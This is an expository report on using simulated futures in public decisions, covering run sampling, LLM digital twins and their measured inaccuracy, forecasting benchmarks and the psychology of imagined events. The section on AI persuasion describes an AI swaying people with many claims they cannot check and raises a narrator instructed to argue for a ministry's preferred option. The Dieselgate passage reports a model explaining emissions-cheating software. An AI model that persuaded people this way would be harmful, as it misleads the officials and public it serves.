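A random draw prevents the official from choosing the runs only if he cannot repeat it. Each draw of five has a 59 per cent chance of containing no bad run, so three attempts would give him at least one such set about 93 per cent of the time. The ministry could prevent this by depositing a numbered list of all 1,000 runs with an outside body, then using the next national lottery draw to decide which ones Parliament sees.

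Five is also a small sample. Parliament would have to watch 29 random runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 100 bad ones. If only 10 runs were bad, it would need to watch about 260.

The ministry could include rare outcomes without exaggerating them by drawing runs at random from each group and labeling each with the number of runs it represents. Parliament might see two bad runs, each representing 50, and three good runs, each representing 300. Viewers might still remember the scenes better than the numbers.

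### Counting all the runs

A summary of all 1,000 runs avoids the sampling problem, but someone still has to choose what it measures. Suppose the town is comparing two flood barriers. With barrier A, 20 houses flood in every run. With barrier B, none flood in 900 runs and 200 flood in each of the other 100. Both barriers average 20 flooded houses per run, so a person who sees only the average would miss the chance of a disaster with barrier B.

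| Definition of a bad run | Barrier A | Barrier B |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 houses flood | 100% of runs | 10% of runs |
| More than 100 houses flood | 0% of runs | 10% of runs |

A salesman for either barrier could pick the definition that favours it. The town can guard against this by choosing the definition before it sees any results, or by asking for the full distribution, which here takes only a sentence to describe. A summary leaves out any problem that nobody thought to count, so viewers also need to examine some individual runs.

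### Letting opponents choose

Parliament could also let the ministry pick five runs and its opponents pick another five. The opponents would have a strong reason to find failures the ministry left out, and they could look for bad outcomes the ministry's summary did not measure.

Parliament could not tell from their selections how common those failures are. If the ministry chose five good runs and the opponents chose five bad ones, Parliament would see the same mixture whether 5 runs in 1,000 ended badly or 995 did. It would also need the overall count of bad runs and, preferably, a random sample of all the runs.

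The opponents also need the complete set of runs and their own program to search it. If both sides used the ministry's program, any failure it didn't find would be absent from both selections. Even separate programs would probably miss the flood plan that jams the gauges if they searched only the predicted readings, because its run would look like one of the safest.

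## How accurate simulated futures are

A random, honestly labelled sample of runs helps Parliament only if the runs resemble what would really happen. Weather forecasters can check their simulations against the actual weather within days. Simulations of a tax or an evacuation are harder to check. They also have to include people, so some researchers and companies now use language models to play those people.

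### The case for simulated populations

A ministry that wants to know how people would react to a new tax can survey them or try the tax in one region, but both take time and money. Other experiments would be too dangerous, such as flooding a town to find out who would stay at home. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes the appeal of using a language model instead. Researchers can question it repeatedly without tiring it, and they can simulate dangerous situations without hurting anyone.

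*Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, argues that simulated individuals and groups could improve our understanding of institutions and social networks, but that current designs need more work before people can rely on them. *Generative Agents* (2023), which describes an early simulated town, proposed using such simulations to test social systems and theories.

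Companies already sell products based on this idea. Peng and colleagues report that the startup Simile, which is based on the Stanford research, raised $100 million, and that another startup, Aaru, raised money at a headline valuation of $1 billion. G. Elliott Morris, who writes about polling, describes Aaru as one of the companies replacing human interviewees with language models in "AI polls".

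*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes a crowd simulation built for emergency planning at a university graduation ceremony. It places about 13,000 agents, made up of 2,928 students and their guests, in a model of the stadium. Of the students, 2,000 bring family or friends, 800 come in groups with other students, and 128 come alone. Each agent can see only a certain distance, and some move differently because of a disability.

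### How a language model plays a person

The usual method requires no new training. The operator gives a language model a description of one person and asks it to answer a question as that person would. If the description is based on a real person, the result is called a digital twin. Peng and colleagues gave each twin its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, about 128,000 characters in all. The topics included personality, reasoning ability and attitudes to money.

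To simulate a society, the twins or invented characters also have to affect one another. In the town that *Generative Agents* describes, a program keeps a diary for each of 25 residents and repeats a cycle:

1. It finds the diary entries that bear on the resident's present situation.
2. From time to time, it has the model draw general conclusions from the diary, a step called reflection.
3. The model uses these memories and conclusions to plan what the resident does next.
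4. The resident acts or speaks, and the program records the event in the diaries of those involved.

The residents started conversations, formed relationships, passed on news and organised group activities. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, they lose coherence within hours of simulated time without memory search and reflection. The overview also describes how these systems grew from that town to societies of a million agents.

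Large simulations take a lot of computation. If a simulation of a graduation called the model once per simulated minute for each of 13,000 people, a simulated hour would take 780,000 calls, and an ensemble of fifty runs would take 39 million. An operator may therefore have to choose between a better model and more runs.

### The first thousand twins

A simulated population can be accurate in three ways. It can reproduce the answers people give in a survey, predict how much an intervention will change what people say or do, or predict how a society will develop. Survey answers are the easiest to check, so most of the evidence concerns them.

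The best-known study is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for two hours each, and a language model then used each transcript to answer survey questions as that person. According to Stanford HAI's brief, the simulations matched people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people matched their own when asked again.

That percentage is the twin's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency, because people do not always answer the same question the same way twice. If someone repeats 80 per cent of her answers two weeks later and her twin matches 68 per cent of her answers, the twin's score is 68/80, or 85 per cent.

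The revised version of Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, gives the raw figures for questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The last column divides each figure by 79.5 per cent, the share of answers that people repeated after two weeks.

| What the model received | Answers matched | Share of people's own consistency |
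|---|---|---|
| Demographic details only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

A twin given only details such as age and sex reached 76 per cent of the possible score. Adding either the two-hour interview or a set of survey answers raised this by 11 points. Another model, which the team trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, matched 75.2 per cent.

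Interviews and surveys improved predictions of personality traits, but not of people's choices in economic games played for real money. The second result may be the most important one for a ministry planning a tax.

Outsiders have had limited means to check the 2024 result. Peng and colleagues note that the data are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. The restriction is reasonable because each agent is a detailed portrait of a real person. Stanford HAI says that researchers must apply for access and that participants can see what their agents are doing.

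### Nineteen new studies

Peng and colleagues built their test on *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset in which Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published the answers of more than 2,000 people so that anyone could build digital twins of them. Peng's team invited these people back for 19 further studies, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods, and put the same questions to their twins. In all, 1,784 people took part, and the team compared them with their twins on 164 outcomes.

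The main measure of accuracy was one minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the gap is one-sixth and the accuracy is 0.83. The team also calculated the correlation between people's and twins' answers to each question. A correlation of 1 means the twins differ from one another exactly as the people do, and 0 means the twins' differences don't help predict the people's.

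| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Language model with no personal data | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full digital twin | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The simulations had an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers. Giving the model hundreds of a person's own answers raised accuracy by only 0.014 over a model given no information about the individual. The gain in correlation was clearer, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people.

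The 2024 study by Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, but it measured something different. It compared each person's answers with their twin's across many questions, whereas Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and made the comparison across many people. A generic twin can do well on the 2024 measure by giving the most common answers, because nearly everyone approves of some things and disapproves of others. To predict which residents will refuse to leave, the town needs twins that capture differences between people, and the lower correlation measures how well they do that.

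The twins were not much better at predicting averages. Their average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, and Peng and colleagues point out that an estimate from a sample of about ten real people would be about as accurate. Adding more twins would not help, because they share the same errors.

These errors follow a pattern. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics. They showed perfect knowledge on questions with a correct answer, and they were more willing than the people they simulated to pay taxes for better healthcare. A ministry that tested a health tax on them would overestimate the public's knowledge and its willingness to pay.

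Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, showed no clear improvement. The highest correlation under any setting was 0.23.

Even weak twins might reduce the number of people a survey has to reach. A pollster can question some people, measure how their answers differ from their twins', and use the difference to correct the answers of a much larger group of twins. At best, this multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − *r*<sup>2</sup>, where *r* is the correlation between people's answers and their twins'. With *r* = 0.2 the factor is 0.96, so a survey of 1,000 people becomes as precise as one of 1,042. With *r* = 0.7 it would match a survey of about 1,960.

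*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) concludes that digital twins must predict enough of the variation between people to justify their cost. It warns that its tests are retrospective, using existing data, and that the models' training data may have included the classic questions.

### A simulated American public

The most thorough independent check is *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, published on 30 September 2026 by Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation. It compared people's answers to three Pew surveys with those of digital twins, one for each person, that ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The samples contained 6,700, 3,398 and 4,981 people, and Pew used only part of the largest survey because of the model's cost (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026).

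The twins' results were off by an average of 12 percentage points across nearly 300 questions. The average error was more than 15 points on about 28 per cent of questions. Pew could not find a simple rule for when the twins would fail. The twins' results somewhat overestimated how many people worried about the cost of healthcare and greatly underestimated how many worried about the price of electricity.

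| Statement | Real adults | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of Donald Trump's performance as president | 34% | 46% |
| Have heard a lot about data centres | 25% | 3% |
| Find it acceptable for immigration officers to cover their faces | 38% | 17% |

The twins were particularly inaccurate about current events. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) shows that real approval of Trump fell from 37 per cent in January to 34 per cent in April, while approval among the twins stayed at 46 per cent. Pew had last measured approval that high in February 2025. The twins were close to the truth about Democrats but missed the decline among Republicans, whose approval they overstated by 19 points in April.

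The simulated public was also far too uniform. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 98 per cent of twins thought China benefits more than the United States from their trade, compared with 42 per cent of real adults. All the twins thought China was growing stronger, but only 62 per cent of real adults did. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins nevertheless exaggerated the differences between demographic groups.

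This uniformity is dangerous in an ensemble because it looks like certainty. Suppose a town runs fifty simulations of an evacuation, and at least 95 per cent of residents leave in every one. The narrow spread might mean that nearly all residents really would leave, or only that the twins are too similar to one another.

Comparing the results with a second model's might reveal some of these errors. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) shows that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on different questions. A ministry could treat disagreement between models as a warning, but agreement would be only weak evidence that they are right, since two models can learn the same mistake.

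The polling firm Verasight reached a similar conclusion. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns tested four popular approaches for the firm. One came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval, where Pew's twins missed by 12, but it was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Larger models and more data did not help. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Pew's figures also support it.

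The difference in accuracy between familiar and new questions matters more to a ministry than the average error. A ministry would use a simulation for questions that nobody has asked yet, since it can look up the answers to familiar ones, such as the president's approval rating, in a newspaper.

### Predicting the effect of a choice

A decision maker usually cares less about what people think now than about what an action would change. Suppose the town is considering a new warning message. Without it, 60 per cent of residents would leave before a flood, and with it 70 per cent would. Two simulators make these predictions:

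| | Leave without the message | Leave with the message | Effect of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real residents | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
| Simulator A | 45% | 55% | +10 points |
| Simulator B | 64% | 64% | 0 |

Simulator B is off by 5 points on average and simulator A by 15, so B would match any survey more closely. But B predicts that the message would not work, while A predicts its effect exactly, because A's errors cancel when the town subtracts one column from the other.

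Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found that this happens in practice. They used an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries, which tested 11 ways of changing people's views or behaviour on climate change. They had three language models answer as each participant and compared the results with two simple regressions fitted to human answers.

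On a 100-point scale, the models' answers differed from people's by 24 to 26 points, about the same as the regressions' 23 to 24. But the models' estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with a little over 4 for the regressions. The models were hardly more likely to estimate the effects accurately in countries where their simulated answers were more realistic.

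A ministry without experimental results would probably choose the prompt that best reproduced ordinary answers. Li and Ji chose a prompt this way, using only participants who had received no intervention. That prompt, which included some answers from similar people, made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For one model, the error in the predicted effect on people's actions rose from 8 points to 44.

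Part of the explanation is that the models made people too consistent. Among real participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and action was only 0.11. In the simulations it ranged from 0.39 to 0.75, depending on the prompt. A simulated resident who believes a flood warning will therefore tend to leave, whereas many real residents would believe it and stay. Li and Ji also reversed the persuasive content of three interventions. This generally reduced the predicted effects on attitudes, but it changed the predicted effects on actions in no consistent direction.

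All three models were small and inexpensive, and a leading model of late 2026 might do better. The regressions also had human data to learn from, which a ministry would lack for a tax that nobody has tried. Still, the study rules out validating a simulation only by checking that it matches averages or distributions of survey answers. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists several published simulation studies that relied on this kind of check.

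Reproducing the results of famous experiments is weak evidence that a simulation can predict what people would do under a new policy. For example, the default effect is people's tendency to keep whatever option someone has already selected for them. Peng and colleagues' digital twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but none in a newly designed one, probably because the model's training data described the classic experiment and its result.

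### Predicting individual lives

A simulated future covers months or years, so it also has to predict how people's lives change. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) reports the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, which tested how well this can be done with good data and no language models. The challenge used data from an American study that had followed children since birth, with almost 13,000 variables on 4,242 families. The organisers asked 160 teams to predict six outcomes when the children were 15, including their school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

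They scored the forecasts by *R*<sup>2</sup>, which is 0 for predicting the average for everybody and 1 for perfect forecasts. The best teams scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An *R*<sup>2</sup> of 0.2 means the typical error is about 11 per cent smaller than it would be from predicting the average, because the square root of 0.8 is 0.89. For 0.05, the reduction is under 3 per cent. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well as the best teams.

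Later work suggests that better algorithms would not have made these predictions much more accurate. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They concluded that researchers should expect many such outcomes to remain unpredictable even with large datasets and complex methods. Some of what shapes a life happens after the last interview or never appears in a questionnaire.

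A population can be predictable even when the individuals in it are not. Suppose each of a town's 10,000 residents has a 60 per cent chance of leaving, independently of the others. Nobody can say who will leave, but the share that does will nearly always be within 1 percentage point of 60. Insurers rely on the same principle.

The principle fails when people follow one another. If the residents belong to ten neighbourhoods and everyone in a neighbourhood does the same thing, the standard deviation of the share that leaves rises from half a percentage point to about 15 points. A simulation must then accurately represent the links between people as well as their individual tendencies. The principle also fails if the model's 60 per cent figure is wrong, because averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person.

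### Predicting how a society develops

Interacting agents are supposed to supply these links, but there is much less evidence about them than about single answers. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023), which used language models to play people in a public emergency, lists several weaknesses. The agents' memories deteriorated in long simulations, their behaviour could become too similar, and they were more rational than real people. When the scenario resembled a real event, they might repeat what the model had read about it.

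Events covered by a model's training data are a poor test of its simulations. If a simulation correctly reproduces a bank run from 2008, the agents may have behaved like real customers, or the model may have repeated the outcome from its training data. A fair test has to use events that happened after the training data ends.

ForecastBench, a forecasting contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests language models on events that have not yet happened. Some of its questions come from public forecasting sites such as Metaculus. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported scores of 0.101 for the best language model and 0.081 for superforecasters, people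 with exceptional forecasting records. It expected the models to catch up around November 2026 if the trend continued.

These results are much better than the twins achieved, and they come from a different task. The models read the news and estimate one probability, without simulating a population. A ministry that only wants the chance of a recession may therefore do better with a forecast than a simulation. But these contests mostly test predictions of what will happen, and a ministry considering a new tax also needs to know what would happen if it introduced the tax.

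Errors at each step can also add up over a long simulation. Pew's twins missed a 3-point decline over three months. A simulation that missed the same decline every quarter for two years would end up 24 points too high, not counting any effect of the error on what the simulated people did.

### Realistic pictures

Video world models can make a simulated future look convincing. They generate a scene frame by frame and respond as a viewer moves through it. When Google DeepMind introduced Genie 3 in August 2025, it said the model could keep a world consistent for a few minutes at 24 frames a second, and retain for up to a minute details that had gone out of view. It also said the model could not reproduce real places with complete geographic accuracy.

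For the town, that limitation matters more than the length of the video. Whether water reaches a street depends on the height of the kerb, the slope and the drains. A video model learns from footage what floods look like, and a street can look real even if its slope is wrong.

Footage is also a biased record of the world. People are much more likely to film a street when it floods than when it doesn't. A model trained on such videos might therefore show a flood far too often when given an image of a rainy street. Its pictures would still pass any test of realism, much as simulator B's answers would pass a comparison with a survey.

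The separate display program that limits what a simulated AI can show could also help here by drawing its pictures from a flood model that engineers have tested against past measurements. Viewers might still trust the pictures more than the numbers.

### Following advice into the future

Some researchers use a simulated society to improve an AI's advice. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, start from the observation that an answer can look harmless and still do damage once people act on it. Their work had support from DARPA, the American military's research agency. The system works in four steps:

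1. A language model answers a user's question.
2. A model, which can be the same one, lists events that might follow if the user took the advice, then events that might follow from those. It marks each as low, medium or high in likelihood and in severity.
3. For the most important events, it names the groups that they would affect, such as small business owners, and describes those groups' likely concerns.
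4. The first model rewrites its answer in the light of these concerns.

The team used a language model to help write 100 test prompts that could each cause indirect harm, and human annotators checked them. The method recognised such prompts more than 20 per cent better than the alternatives. On established safety tests, another language model compared the rewritten answers with those from rival methods and preferred the rewritten ones more than 70 per cent of the time on average. The advantage was smaller for prompts with a harmful request hidden in a long story.

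One historical case comes closer to a forecast. Sun and colleagues wrote a prompt, without names or dates, in which an engineering manager asked for software that would detect emissions tests and adjust the engine, as Volkswagen's did in the Dieselgate scandal. The model's first answer explained how to build the software. The simulation then predicted an official investigation and public anger, and the revised answer advised strongly against the plan.

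However, the model's training data probably included Dieselgate, so it could have recognised the story without the names. The team did not check in any of the other tests whether a predicted event took place, so the results show that predicting consequences leads to more cautious advice, but not whether the predictions are right. Of the mistakes the team examined in the predicted chains, 72 per cent were causal, such as an event that did not follow from the one before it. Sun and colleagues also say that their method does not model how uncertain each chain of events is, so a viewer could not tell whether to expect a plausible story once in three cases or once in 3,000.

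### When the simulation is exact

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested a perfect simulation with AI agents in place of human viewers. In games and robot tasks, nine models could try an action in an exact copy of the environment before taking it for real, so the simulated result was always correct.

Six of the nine models did worse on average with access to the copy, one did equally well, and two improved slightly. GPT-5 succeeded in 47 per cent of tasks without it and 48 per cent with it. Llama 4 Maverick, which consulted the copy in nearly every task, fell from 35 to 27 per cent. When Qian and colleagues required every model to simulate before acting, average results fell further.

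The agents' mistakes came from how they used the simulations. Some rarely ran any. Others kept simulating and replanning without making progress, and results tended to be worse on tasks where agents ran more simulations. Many agents used a simulation to confirm a guess and became more confident in it even when it was wrong. Qian and colleagues recommend proposing several explanations or actions, simulating each one and comparing the results.

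In one of the exceptions, a game in which a character has to cross a frozen lake without falling in, GPT-5's success rate rose from 77 to 89 per cent. The study did not test Claude or Gemini, and stronger models have appeared since, so the figures may understate what agents can do with a simulation. The town's officials, though human, could also run one simulation of the plan they already prefer and stop there.

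## How seeing simulated futures changes people's choices

An official who simulates only the plan she already prefers is doing on a computer what people ordinarily do in their heads. Psychologists have studied this habit since the 1970s, mostly by asking people to picture an event and then judge how likely it is. Nearly all of this work concerns imagined futures rather than computed ones, but it is still relevant to the town facing the storm, whose officials need to know whether watching a simulated flood will change their judgement more than the simulation justifies.

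### Judging a future by how easily it comes to mind

Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, proposed that people often estimate probabilities by running a kind of mental simulation. For example, someone who wonders whether two friends will get on imagines their first meeting. The more easily a story leads from the starting point to an outcome, the more likely that outcome seems. Kahneman and Tversky compared this to running a statistical model many times with random draws, as a forecast centre does with an ensemble. Unlike the centre, which counts the runs that end in a flood, a person judges the chance of a flood by how easily one comes to mind.

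Their experiments looked at how people imagine undoing an event. In one story, a Mr Jones dies when a teenager on drugs drives a truck into his car at a junction. Some students read that he had taken an unusual route home, and others that he had left work early. All completed the family's thought, "If only...". Of those who read about the unusual route, 33 imagined a different route and 2 a different departure time. Of those who read that he had left early, 16 imagined a different time and 8 a different route.

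No student suggested that Jones might have reached the junction two or three seconds earlier, although that would have saved him. The students removed surprising details from the story but didn't change ordinary quantities such as timing.

Kahneman and Tversky also suggested some biases that nobody had yet tested. They thought people judge a scenario's plausibility much more by its weakest link than by how many links it has, which makes long plans look safer than they are. If an evacuation needs 20 independent steps to go right, and each has a 97 per cent chance, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.97<sup>20</sup>, or 54 per cent. They also expected people to underestimate slow changes, and to think outcomes with one good story are more likely than outcomes that could come about in many unlikely ways.

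Extra detail can even make an event seem more likely, although it can never raise the event's probability. "The town floods this winter" must be at least as probable as "a landslide blocks the river and the town floods this winter", because the town could also flood without a landslide. Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1983 that people often rank the more detailed description as more likely. Cheng, Fong and colleagues repeated one version of the experiment in a preregistered study of 1,032 people. Their results for the best-known case, a character sketch of a woman called Linda, supported the original finding. A simulated run consists almost entirely of such details, down to which street floods first, so a viewer could easily give a single run too much weight.

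### Experiments on imagined events

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes two experiments. In the first, conducted before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In the second, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups did not differ in the season record they predicted. In both experiments, some students also had to explain the imagined event, which made no difference.

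Imagining can also affect what people do. In a 1982 field study by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter, homeowners who imagined watching and enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when they later had the chance. The study measured purchases rather than opinions, but it tested only one pleasant product, so it gives little idea of how officials would react to a simulated flood.

Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues describe that study in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012), a reprint of work from 1985. They argue that the effect depends on how easy the event is to imagine. When people struggle to picture an outcome, trying to can make it seem less likely. In the town's case, a flood is easy to picture, but the lost wages and postponed hospital appointments caused by evacuating are not.

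A viewer may also replay a simulation. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) tested how repetition affects how plausible imagined events seem. Each of 30 students listed familiar people, places and objects, which the researchers combined at random into 90 prompts. The student had 12.5 seconds per prompt to imagine a positive, negative or neutral encounter. A day later, the students imagined half of the events three more times, then imagined all 90 again and rated their plausibility from 1 to 5.

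| Type of event | Imagined once that day | Imagined four times that day | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.47 | 2.81 | +0.34 |
| Negative | 2.27 | 2.77 | +0.50 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 | +0.13 |

The change for neutral events was small enough to be due to chance. Students rated emotional events as less plausible than neutral ones at first, but as equally plausible after repetition. Students whose emotional arousal rose most with repetition also tended to show the largest rise in plausibility, though this is only a correlation. Because the encounters were invented, there is no way to tell which ratings were right.

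People can also change their behaviour by predicting it. Greenwald (1988), in *The Self-Prophecy Effect*, found that asking people whether they would vote raised turnout, although in his second experiment it did not do so among people who had seldom voted before. An AI that told a resident "you will probably stay at home" might influence her too, but Greenwald's voters made their own predictions, and people may respond differently to a machine's prediction about them.

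Much of this evidence is old or comes from small samples, and related findings have not all held up when retested. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) repeated two experiments on whether people think about unlikely events more abstractly than likely ones. The original experiments found an effect with 20 and 34 participants, but the repeats found none with 115 and 120. Carroll studied a different question, so this does not refute his result, and Szpunar and Schacter found an effect in the same direction as his. Still, the failed replications are a good reason to trust the direction of the imagining effect more than its size.

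### When an AI supplies the forecast

Studies of AI forecasting assistants come closer to the proposal, although they mostly test assistants that give numbers and reasons instead of scenes. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December 2023. The team randomly gave each person one of three chatbots. Two ran on GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model. The team told one of these to follow the methods of superforecasters, and the other to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events had happened before. The control group had an older, weaker model that did not make forecasts.

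The table shows the average error, measured so that people's scores on different questions are comparable. Lower scores are better. The last column leaves out a question about Bitcoin that had an unusually large effect on the results.

| Assistant | All six questions | Without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Instructed to forecast well | 0.68 | 0.40 |
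| Instructed to be biased | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Both of the newer assistants helped. Across all six questions, the biased one helped about as much as the good one, even though its own forecasts were much worse. When the researchers asked it directly, it put the number of refugees and migrants at almost six times the true figure.

The results for single questions suggest that even a bad estimate may have helped users who had little idea of the answer, by bringing them closer to the right scale. Few people know roughly how many AI papers appear in a month. The biased assistant's direct forecast of that number was more than four times too high, yet its users had an average error of 0.47, compared with 0.68 in the control group. On the price of a dollar in roubles, which anyone can look up, the biased assistant was 70 per cent too high and its users did worse than the control group, with an average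 error of 0.78 against 0.67. Schoenegger and colleagues did not test this explanation, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the study does not isolate the reason for the gain.

If the explanation is right, wrong advice does the most harm to people who already know something about the subject. The town's officials know their river well, so they are more like the rouble forecasters than the forecasters in the AI papers.

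*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) is a pilot study of how people use such advice. Teams of three discussed questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money on events. Only some teams had an AI model, but everyone entered their own forecasts. Ming then sorted the people who had AI by how they had used it. Scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so lower is better, and answering 50 per cent every time gives a score of 25.

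| Forecaster | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| Questioned the AI and reasoned with it | 9 | 3.8 |
| Four AI models alone, on average | – | 5.5 |
| The market | – | 3.5 |

People who used the AI to check a guess did worse than if they had answered 50 per cent to every question, while the nine who reasoned with it came close to the market's accuracy. Qian and colleagues' AI agents also often used their simulations to check guesses.

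These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so their habits may not have caused their scores. Those who reasoned with the AI were also more curious and more willing to admit they might be wrong. It is fairer to compare everyone who had AI with those who did not. People with AI averaged about 13.6, weighted by group size, and people without it averaged 14.7. By this measure, access to the AI hardly helped, even though the AI alone scored 5.5.

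### An AI that argues

Experiments on AI persuasion test a more direct kind of influence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran almost 19,000 conversations about British policy questions and charitable giving. In the policy experiments, people rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again.

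Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat. The AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Debaters who then spent about eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them did not improve significantly. In another experiment, professional canvassers or the AI asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI by about 21 pence.

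The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were wrong.

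A simulation differs from this persuasive AI in some reassuring ways. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade people, whereas a flood model has no such instruction. The AI could also answer objections as they came up, which a finished simulation cannot do. Hackenburg and colleagues studied text, and no participant watched a simulated future.

The finding about quantity applies more readily to simulations. A minute of simulated flood can contain far more detail than a 14-minute chat, and a viewer may treat each detail as evidence. If people are persuaded by how much they are told and cannot tell which parts are true, an inaccurate simulation could persuade them as much as an accurate one. Adding a narrator increases the risk. A chatbot that explains the runs and answers the viewer's questions has nearly the same role as the AI in the experiments, and a ministry that favours one option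 could instruct it to argue for that option.

Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who took part again, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. This fading matters for an election campaign, which has to keep people's support until the vote, but it does not help a town whose officials watch the simulation and decide that afternoon.

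### What people do without a simulator

Defenders of simulated futures can accept all of this evidence and still recommend looking at them, because officials without a simulator still imagine the future. They usually picture the storm once, as a version of the last flood they remember, so the fair comparison is between that picture and fifty computed runs.

Kahneman and Tversky's work supports the ensemble in this comparison. None of their students thought of moving Mr Jones's car by a few seconds, but ECMWF creates ensemble members by making small shifts of that kind, so an ensemble covers many futures that people would not think of. It also counts every failure that the model can represent, however dull. In the evacuation with 20 steps, about 23 of 50 runs would contain at least one failure, and an official could see at a glance that the plan would succeed only slightly more than half the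 time.

When people imagine how events could have gone differently, they also tend to change whatever they are paying attention to. When students took the perspective of the truck driver's family, 68 per cent imagined the accident away by keeping him away from the junction. When they took the perspective of Mr Jones's family, only 28 per cent mentioned the driver. A minister thinking about a tax may vary what the ministry does and forget that employers, banks and other countries will act too. A simulator can vary what all of them do, provided someone has built them into it.

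Even the effect of repetition may be useful. The students in Szpunar and Schacter's study at first found unpleasant events less plausible than neutral ones. If officials ignore a serious flood risk because they have never pictured it, watching a simulated flood several times could make their estimate more accurate. In a town that flooded last year, officials may already overestimate the risk, and repeated viewing could raise their estimate further.

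There is some evidence that combining people with models improves forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues describe a 2023 system that merged human and machine forecasts and did better than people alone. In an earlier project, forecasters who could look up how often similar events had happened beat statistical models. An ensemble gives similar help, since it shows how often an outcome occurs. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) summarises work by Abels and Lenaerts, who found that mixed groups of people and language models did better than groups of either alone. The people were individually less accurate than the models, but their answers varied more.

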